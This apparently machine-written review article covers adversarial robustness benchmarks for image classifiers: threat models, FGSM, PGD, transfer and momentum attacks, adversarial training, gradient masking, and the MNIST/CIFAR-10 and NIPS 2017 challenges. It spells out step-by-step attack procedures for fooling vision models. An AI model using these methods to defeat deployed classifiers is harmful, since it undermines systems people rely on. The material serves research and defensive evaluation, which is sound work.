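# Public challenges and benchmark datasets for adversarial robustness in computer vision

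## Adversarial examples and what a public test must specify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. In computer vision the model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation, and it is often too faint to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of two seemingly identical pictures of a panda, only one of which the network labels correctly.

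Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and one of their comparisons shows why adversarial robustness needs its own tests. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of the images right after they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to 0%.

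Ordinary testing misses adversarial examples because it measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and finds failures only by random sampling. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). An attacker, however, searches for the fault deliberately. Since 2017, researchers have used public competitions, leaderboards and shared datasets to do the same. The organizers of each had to settle the same few questions before anyone could compute a score.

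### The rules for the attacker

A threat model states what an attacker knows, what it may change and by how much, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because the attacker could then replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one wrong label chosen in advance. The choice matters more on datasets with many near-identical classes, such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet because getting a model to mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman proves little. Targeted attacks are harder to carry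 out but easier to defend against, because the model has to resist only one wrong label.

A public test must also specify what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals, and tests differ widely in what access they allow instead. Some let the attacker send images to the model and read a confidence score for each label. Others return only the label, and an attack that uses only labels is called decision-based. The strictest allow no queries. If a test allows queries, its rules must also specify how many. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered more than 100,000 queries not unusual for a black-box attack, while the US standards agency NIST (2025) says recent methods typically use fewer than 1,000. The settings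 differ, but a query limit that protects a model one year may well not protect it a few years later.

A defence that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. This is the case for white-box rules, even though they look unrealistic because few companies publish their weights. Carlini and colleagues also apply Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret, although it may keep a replaceable key secret.

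*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, also distinguishes attackers by their access to the input. A digital attacker sets the exact numbers that enter the model, for instance by uploading a file. A physical attacker places an object in front of a camera and must accept whatever angle, distance and light the camera captures. Many physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible printed or pasted pattern, confined to one region, that causes a model to err. Such patches are not designed to be faint, so the usual measures of an attack's size suit them poorly.

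### How large a change

For digital attacks, two measures of size dominate. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th pixel value, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

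An image in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 8/255 (about 0.031), the L-infinity distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. If instead a single pixel changes from black to white, three values change by 1 each, so the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first in L-infinity.

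L-infinity and L2 limits are therefore not interchangeable. Every change within 8/255 in L-infinity is also within 1.74 in L2, but an L2 limit of 1.74 allows many concentrated changes that the L-infinity limit forbids. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained to resist L-infinity perturbations gains only limited resistance under other distances.

A test's epsilon, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation size it allows. The number is meaningless without the scale of the pixel values. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an epsilon of 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and of 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the second scale, the MNIST epsilon would be about 77. Papers also calculate L2 distance differently. Szegedy and colleagues averaged the squared pixel differences before taking the square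 root, so their figure of 0.065 for a 784-pixel digit corresponds to a plain L2 distance of 1.8.

The images also limit how large epsilon can sensibly be. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

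These limits on pixel changes are a crude stand-in for whether a person would still classify the image correctly. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limits do not match real threats, and that a model that resists small pixel changes may still fail in real-world use. They defend the limits as a minimum because a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

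### How attackers find the change

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, as training does. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the weights shows how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

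The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each pixel value, and shifts each value by epsilon in that direction. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

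Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small shifts to networks behaving nearly linearly, since small contributions to a sum add up when they all have the same sign. For example, a single unit might multiply each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of size 0.01 and add the results. If every input moves by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. If the inputs move in random directions instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. This also explains the contrast between random noise and chosen perturbations on MNIST.

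Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative white-box attack. It replaces the one large step with many small ones of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, takes a step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for moving the image back within the limit after each step. If a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and epsilon is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM extrapolates along a straight line.

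To justify using PGD as a standard for measuring robustness, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that their search could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

A transfer attack needs no gradient from the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a model of its own, the surrogate model, and uses them against the target, in the hope that both make the same mistakes. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build a surrogate from labels alone:

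1. Collect a few images of the right general kind, for instance ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the surrogate on these labelled images.
4. Make new images by nudging the old ones in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, then go back to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, run a white-box attack such as FGSM on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

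With 800 queries, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, both at an epsilon of 0.3. An attacker with no query access can train several surrogate models on similar data and look for images that fool all of them. The success of this approach is hard to predict. Kurakin and colleagues say that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples carry over from one model to another, depending on the models and the data.

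### Training on attacks

The defence that most later work builds on is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of a given image that produces the highest loss. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average over the data ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so in practice trainers use PGD to approximate it. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered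 images. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new attacks.

Adversarial training with PGD takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. The seven PGD steps per image used for CIFAR-10 require seven additional gradient computations before each update. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3% for the same architecture. The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to a single class.

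The attack used inside the training loop matters just as much. Goodfellow and colleagues had already cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large epsilon and then attacked them with PGD, they found no robustness. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how that can happen. If the inner maximum is only a single FGSM step, the network can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface so that the step fails to find a strong adversarial example. Networks trained this way did the latter. FGSM run against them produced images that even undefended models classified easily.

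### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of sixteen levels before classifying. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither FGSM nor PGD has a direction to follow, even though the images that fool the classifier still exist. Random resizing of the input has a similar effect because the gradient at one size is a poor guide to the gradient at the next. A long chain of repeated processing can also mask gradients by making them vanish or explode.

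Papernot and colleagues measured how a weak model can look strong in this way. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when run directly on the model, but on 38.54% when run on a surrogate and transferred. The direct attack should have done at least as well, because it had full access to the model. When they trained at 0.3 instead, the gap nearly disappeared, with success rates of 0.91% for the direct attack and 1.31% for the transferred one.

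Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that one leading conference, ICLR, had accepted for 2018 and that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients; new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. The same paper lists five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one
- an attack with no size limit fails on some images
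- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger epsilon does not raise the success rate

Reviewers came to treat passing the checklist as proof that a defence did not rely on gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass all five and still get its score from masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might be incomplete.

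### Two kinds of score

Public tests score robustness to attacks in one of two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the test's attacks, with perturbations no larger than its epsilon. Minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation found that changes the model's answer on an image, and the test reports the mean or median over its images. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, chose the median for their contest so that a few extreme images could not dominate the score.

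An invented test set of three images shows how the two behave. The entries under the images are the smallest L2 perturbations each attack finds.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.3 | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.7 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, attack P | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 67% | 67% | 0.9 |
| Model A, attack Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 100% | 67% | 0.8 |
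| Model A, best of both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Model B, best of both | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

At an epsilon of 0.7, model A classifies two of the three images correctly under each attack alone, but only one image is classified correctly under all the attacks, because they fool different images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to take the worst result for each image across all attacks before averaging. Reporting only the most successful attack would have put model A's accuracy at two thirds instead of one third.

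Which model is better depends on the measure. Model B has higher robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.3, but model A has higher robust accuracy at 0.7 and a higher median distance. Robust accuracy at one epsilon doesn't show what happens just beyond it, so a test that stopped at 0.3 would miss model B's sharp drop in accuracy between 0.3 and 0.7. The median distance can be computed without choosing an epsilon, but it doesn't reflect the weakness on image 1, which would matter most to someone whose system must never fail on a small change.

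### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Each distance in such a table is the smallest anyone found, and a smaller one may exist. Robust accuracy is similarly uncertain. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but the model may still be vulnerable if an attack fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and better attacks can only lower the measured figure.

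Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state this in terms of loss. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss under the worst allowed perturbations and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the average loss under the ones that a particular attack $f$ finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f) \ge 0$$

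Testing on more images brings an ordinary accuracy estimate closer to the true value, but it does not correct the error caused by an attack that misses adversarial examples. That error always makes the model look more robust than it is.

The error from testing with a weak attack can be small or very large. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% to below 10% at the same epsilon of 8. Their attack estimates the slope from pairs of queries instead of computing the gradient. Some published figures could not have been true. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, which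 is impossible because at any epsilon above 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into a plain grey square.

A benchmark that fixes its attacks as well as its images is inherently open to this error, because defenders can tune their models to the listed attacks. There are two remedies in principle, verification and adaptive attacks. Verification proves mathematically that no perturbation within a given limit changes a model's answer. This guarantees the result for the images checked, but often takes too much computation for networks of even modest size. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Designing one takes labour, and a defence's inventor, who knows it best, has the least reason to break it. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten proposing new ones. They add that Athalye and colleagues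 spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the NIPS 2017 contest, argued for competitions because a researcher who tests a new defence against attacks of their own choosing cannot tell whether a good result reflects a strong defence or weak attacks. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and compete for a prize, and defenders submit working programs, so nobody has to reimplement the defences. The organisers called the result a "useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a proof but much closer to a real security situation than a defender's own tests.

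The argument is sound, but a contest still gives only an upper bound, and its rules limit how tight the attackers can make that bound. In the 2017 contest, attackers could not query the models they attacked. Brendel and colleagues, one of whom had helped to organise that contest, thought this made the defenders' task much simpler than facing attacks tailored to each model.

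## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

In the summer of 2017 Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT invited the public to attack two of its networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The group had trained both adversarially with PGD. The networks stayed fixed, and anyone with a better attack could submit it. Mądry and colleagues announced the challenges in the paper that described the training, partly to support their claim that secure neural networks were "within reach".

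### The rules

MNIST has 70,000 images, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of objects in ten classes. Each dataset reserves 10,000 images for testing, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), which used both of the group's networks as targets.

An entry was a single file containing altered copies of all 10,000 test images. An attacker could change every pixel, but each by no more than the L-infinity epsilon from the group's paper, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10. Any wrong label counted as a success. The organisers checked that the file respected the limit, ran the network on it, and emailed back the predicted label for each image and the overall accuracy. That accuracy was the attacker's score, and lower was better.

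The MNIST challenge used a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. A network of this design classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 challenge used a much larger residual network.

### The phase with secret weights

At first the organisers published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights secret. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of each weights file so anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. Attackers therefore had to rely on transfer attacks, but they had an unusual advantage because the published code let them train surrogate models that differed from the target only in their random starting point.

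The leaderboard on the page *mnist challenge* (2017) opened on 28 June with the organisers' own attacks, the best of which reduced the network's accuracy to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr lowered it to 94.36% a day later, and to 93.54% on 5 July by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. The best entry of the phase, on 25 September, reduced accuracy to 92.76% using AdvGAN, which trains a second neural network to produce the perturbations.

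Nobody beat the organisers' best black-box attack on CIFAR-10. The lowest black-box accuracy on the page *cifar10 challenge* (2017) is 63.39%, from a PGD attack that the organisers entered on the opening day, 12 July. The choice of surrogate model made a large difference. The same FGSM attack left the target model with 67.25% accuracy when the organisers computed it on an adversarially trained copy and 85.23% when they computed it on an ordinarily trained one.

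These black-box figures apply only to attackers who cannot query the model. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) later attacked the same two networks with up to 5,000 queries per image, reading the loss each time. Their method shifts every pixel up or down by epsilon, then reverses the direction for the whole image, for each half, for each quarter and so on, keeping a reversal only if the loss does not fall. It cut MNIST accuracy to 91.47%, slightly below AdvGAN's figure. It cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 47.16%, about 16 percentage points lower than the best transfer attack did, and successful attacks took 569 queries on average. So most of the CIFAR-10 network's apparent advantage against black-box attackers came from the ban on queries.

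### After the release of the weights

The organisers released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December, and opened a white-box leaderboard for each. The MNIST challenge stopped taking entries on 3 May 2022. Researchers now use RobustBench to find CIFAR-10 records.

| Accuracy of the challenge network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best black-box entry | 92.76% (September 2017) | 63.39% (July 2017, organisers' own) |
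| Organisers' PGD, one run | 92.52% (November 2017) | 47.04% (December 2017) |
| PGD with random restarts | 89.62% (November 2017, organisers' own, 50 restarts) | 45.21% (August 2018, Tianhang Zheng, 10 restarts) |
| Later white-box attack | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.03% (October 2019) |

On MNIST, the organisers' strongest initial attack left the model with 89.62% accuracy. Almost four years and a dozen listed entries later, Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack reduced this to 88.00%, a difference of 162 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the organisers started with a single PGD run, and accuracy fell by about three points from there. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the last CIFAR-10 figure in the table.

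An existing attack, ordinary PGD, can produce much of this small decline. On CIFAR-10, ten restarts of PGD account for 1.8 of the three points. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.21% by tuning PGD's settings. This was lower than any attack then on the leaderboard had achieved, including their own new attack, which reached 88.36%.

Their new attack, MultiTargeted, addresses a weakness that helps explain why restarts matter. Suppose an image belongs to class 0 and the attacker can push it left or right. Pushing right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake class 0 within the limit. Pushing left far enough makes class 2 overtake class 0. An attack that follows whichever wrong class is currently ahead will go right if it starts on the right, and will reach the limit without succeeding. If each side is equally likely as a starting point, at least one of two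 random starts succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted makes a separate attempt for each wrong class, so in this example it always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues give no such guarantee for deep networks, and they constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

The small fall in accuracy is good evidence that the original evaluation was sound. If PGD had missed many adversarial examples, attackers with the weights, a public ranking and years to work would probably have found many of them. Other defences of the period, such as PixelDefend, lost most of their reported accuracy to outside attacks.

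It is not proof, though, because many of the entries were variants of PGD and may miss the same adversarial examples. The leaderboards also scored each file separately, and taking the worst result for each image across all entries might well give an accuracy below 88.00%. A single PGD run would have been a poor guide to robustness on MNIST, since the organisers' 50 restarts lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than all the later entries together.

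### Attacks under other distances

In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues described their approach as specifying a security guarantee against "any adversary". In the published abstract, they narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The challenges tested one such class, attackers bound by an L-infinity limit, and researchers soon attacked the MNIST network without that limit.

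In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) used an attack that keeps a combination of the L2 and L1 distances small. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. This attack tends to change a few pixels a lot. They computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks and transferred them to the challenge network. At one setting, 99.6% of these untargeted attacks succeeded, with an average L1 distance of 57.7, compared with 270.5 for PGD at a similar success rate.

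Sharma and Chen argue that their examples look only slightly distorted, but the changes were not small in L2 distance, which averaged 5.8 at that setting. Mądry and colleagues show digits altered by an L2 distance of no more than 4 that they say people would misread too. At a milder setting, with an average L2 distance of 2.6, the success rate was 39.9%.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence because it reports, for each image, the smallest change that fooled the network across many attacks. Besides L-infinity and L2 distance, it uses L0 distance, the number of pixels changed. It compares the challenge group's released network with an undefended one and with one that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. In each cell below, the first figure is the median minimum adversarial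 distance and the second is robust accuracy at the epsilon given.

| Distance | Undefended network | Network with rounded pixels | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, epsilon 0.3 | 0.08; 0% | 0.34; 64% | 0.34; 88% |
| L2, epsilon 1.5 | 1.1; 8% | 0.9; 3% | 1.4; 35% |
| Pixels changed, epsilon 12 | 9; 19% | 11; 38% | 4; 0% |

The adversarially trained network was much more robust than the undefended one under L-infinity, the distance it had trained on. Most of that advantage disappeared under L2. Schott and colleagues say that the L2 perturbations needed to fool it are as small as those for undefended networks, but this is slightly overstated, since its accuracy under L2 attack was 35%, against 8% for the undefended network. When they counted changed pixels, the adversarially trained network was less robust than the undefended one. Changing four pixels was enough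 to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the undefended network.

Even the L-infinity result depends heavily on the chosen limit. The network kept 88% accuracy at 0.3, but its median distance was 0.34, so it misclassified about half of the images at that limit. Schott and colleagues, who were proposing a rival model, point out that theirs would have won at 0.35, although it lost at 0.3. When Sharma and Chen retrained the challenge network for a larger limit, with an epsilon of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on unaltered images, about what a network would score by giving the same answer every time.

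### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues had themselves found much of the explanation by inspecting the MNIST network's weights. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, the network used only three, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter like that does not combine neighbouring pixels. It takes one pixel value $x$ and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

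for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The output is zero for every pixel value below the threshold $\beta/\alpha$.

Thresholding filters work well on MNIST because almost every pixel is close to black (0) or white (1). For example, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3. If the filter's threshold is 0.5, it still outputs zero, and the change never reaches the rest of the network. A white pixel lowered to 0.7 stays above the threshold, although the filter's output shrinks.

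An L2 limit lets the attacker succeed by making large changes to a few pixels. The network usually withstands a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which gives an L2 distance of $28 \times 0.3 = 8.4$. With an L2 distance of only 1.4, an attacker can change about eight pixels by 0.5 each, or two pixels all the way from black to white. A limit on the number of changed pixels helps the attacker even more, because it doesn't limit how much each one changes.

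The thresholds probably also explain why Mądry and colleagues missed the problem. They tested the network under L2 with PGD and reported good accuracy even at an epsilon of 4.5. But below a threshold the filter's output is flat, so its gradient is zero and PGD can't detect that pushing a black pixel further would eventually change the output. Schott and colleagues saw the same failure. Their L2 version of PGD found a median distance of 4.8, while the decision-based Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, found 1.4. The network that was so robust in the L-infinity challenge therefore seems to have unintentionally masked its gradients under L2.

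Thresholding explains only part of the L-infinity result. The network with rounded pixels reached 64% at 0.3 without adversarial training, 24 points short of 88%. Mądry and colleagues also tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, but PGD fooled that network on every test image. On CIFAR-10, pixel values spread across the whole range, so no threshold separates them as neatly. This may partly explain why the CIFAR-10 network, trained in the same way, had only half the robust accuracy even though it was tested at a much smaller epsilon.

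## The NIPS 2017 competition on attacks and defences

Mądry's group gave the public two fixed networks to attack. That summer, the research group Google Brain ran a contest as part of the 2017 NIPS conference, with many entrants submitting attacks and many submitting defences. It tested every attack against every defence, and the data-science site Kaggle hosted the leaderboard. The contest opened in July and closed on 1 October, after three optional practice rounds.

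### Rules

The competition had three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them on their own machines. An attack program received images and had to return altered copies. In the targeted track, it also received a target label for each image. A defence program received images and had to return a label for each.

Kurakin and colleagues wanted images that no team could have trained on but that existing ImageNet classifiers could handle, so that entrants would not have to build their own classifiers. They gathered new photographs of things in ImageNet's categories, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of these images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

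For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew an L-infinity limit, epsilon, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 and gave it to the attack program. If a returned image broke the limit, they moved the pixel values that exceeded it back within range. A program had 500 seconds per batch. This was tight for an attack that takes many gradient steps on several networks at once, so teams had to choose between using more networks and taking more steps.

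Attacks could not query the defences, unlike in the Adversarial Vision Challenge a year later, and attackers did not know which defences they would face. They therefore had to rely on transfer attacks, and the leading teams used public ImageNet networks as surrogate models.

### Scoring

An attack earned a point each time it fooled one defence on one image, and a defence earned a point for each altered image it classified correctly. Let $D$ be the set of defences, $A$ the set of attacks from both attack tracks, $N$ the number of images, $I_k$ the $k$-th image and $y_k$ its correct label. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The scores of an untargeted attack $a$ and a defence $d$ were then

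$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \ne y_k\big] \qquad S(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

A targeted attack scored only when the defence returned the target label. Programs that crashed or ran out of time did not count as opponents. The published points and scores imply that 145 of the 156 attacks and 105 of the 107 defences counted.

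Both formulas are unweighted averages over all opponents, so a defence gained as much by resisting a weak attack as by resisting a strong one. Many of the attacks were weak. Of the 156, 65 were targeted, and the organisers describe targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones.

After the contest, the organisers also computed a worst-case score for each defence, which is its accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most:

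$$W(d) = \min_{a \in A}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

This score did not affect the ranking.

### Averages and worst cases

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. The table lists the five highest-ranked defences, the defence with the best worst-case score, and the organisers' best baseline.

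| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average score was close to what it would have been with no attacks. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a paper about the contest's rerun, reports that the winner had an error rate of 1.7% on the unaltered development images. The typical attack therefore lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points, while the worst one lowered it by more than 80.

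Each defence's accuracy was averaged over 145 attacks, so one very damaging attack had little effect on the result. Without the attack that cut its accuracy to 11.8%, TSAIL's average would have risen only from 95.3% to 95.9%. Rafael Moraes's entry had the highest accuracy against its worst attack but finished 24th. It took 17 seconds per batch, the same as the baseline, while the top five took between 51 and 129.

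For a security claim, a defence's worst-case score is a much better measure than its average. The average has some merit, because an attacker who cannot query a model cannot know which of the 145 attacks will work best against it. But such an attacker is unlikely to choose at random from a field that includes the weakest entries, and anyone who can submit several versions of an image needs only one to succeed.

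Even the worst-case score can overstate robustness, because it uses the single most damaging attack for the whole dataset. Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing the worst attack for each image, which could lower the figures in the last column but not raise them. The best defence in the competition therefore had a robust accuracy of at most 53.6% under these attacks.

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran the five best 2017 attacks against TSAIL's defence and counted an image as correct only if the defence classified all five versions correctly. Its accuracy was 0.04%. The epsilon was 32 out of 255, twice the contest's maximum, which must partly explain the low accuracy. Without the two most damaging attacks, which had finished only fourth and fifth in the untargeted track, accuracy was 13.4%.

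The attacks' success also varied widely by defence. TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, but only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up, by Sangxia Huang, averaged 77.7% and had the best worst-case score of any attack, 34.1%. Both were far ahead of plain FGSM, which averaged 34.6%. TSAIL also won the targeted track, with 40.2%, but every targeted attack met at least one defence against which it never produced the target label.

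The organisers concluded that practical systems might reach "reasonable" robustness when attackers have no access to the model. The worst-case results give little support for this, because each of the top five defences lost more than 60 percentage points to at least one attack that another team had built without knowing which defences it would face.

### The momentum attack

TSAIL's attack addresses a difficulty with transfer attacks. FGSM's single large step often fails to fool even the surrogate model. An iterative attack almost always fools the surrogate, but it follows that network's peculiarities so closely that the result may not fool any other. TSAIL kept the iteration and added momentum, a standard device in training, which combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps:

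$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1} \qquad\qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The untargeted attack works as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, with the running total $g$ at zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and divide it by the sum of its absolute values so that no step dominates because its gradient happens to be large.
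3. Multiply the running total by the decay factor $\mu$ and add the new gradient.
4. Shift every pixel value by $\epsilon/T$ in the direction of the running total's sign, keeping it within the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $T$ steps are complete.

TSAIL used ten steps and a decay factor of 1. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, −1 and 2 in successive steps. An ordinary iterative attack would move the value up, down and up. The momentum attack follows the running totals, which are 3, 2 and 4, so it moves the value up all three times despite the brief reversal, which may reflect only a peculiarity of the surrogate.

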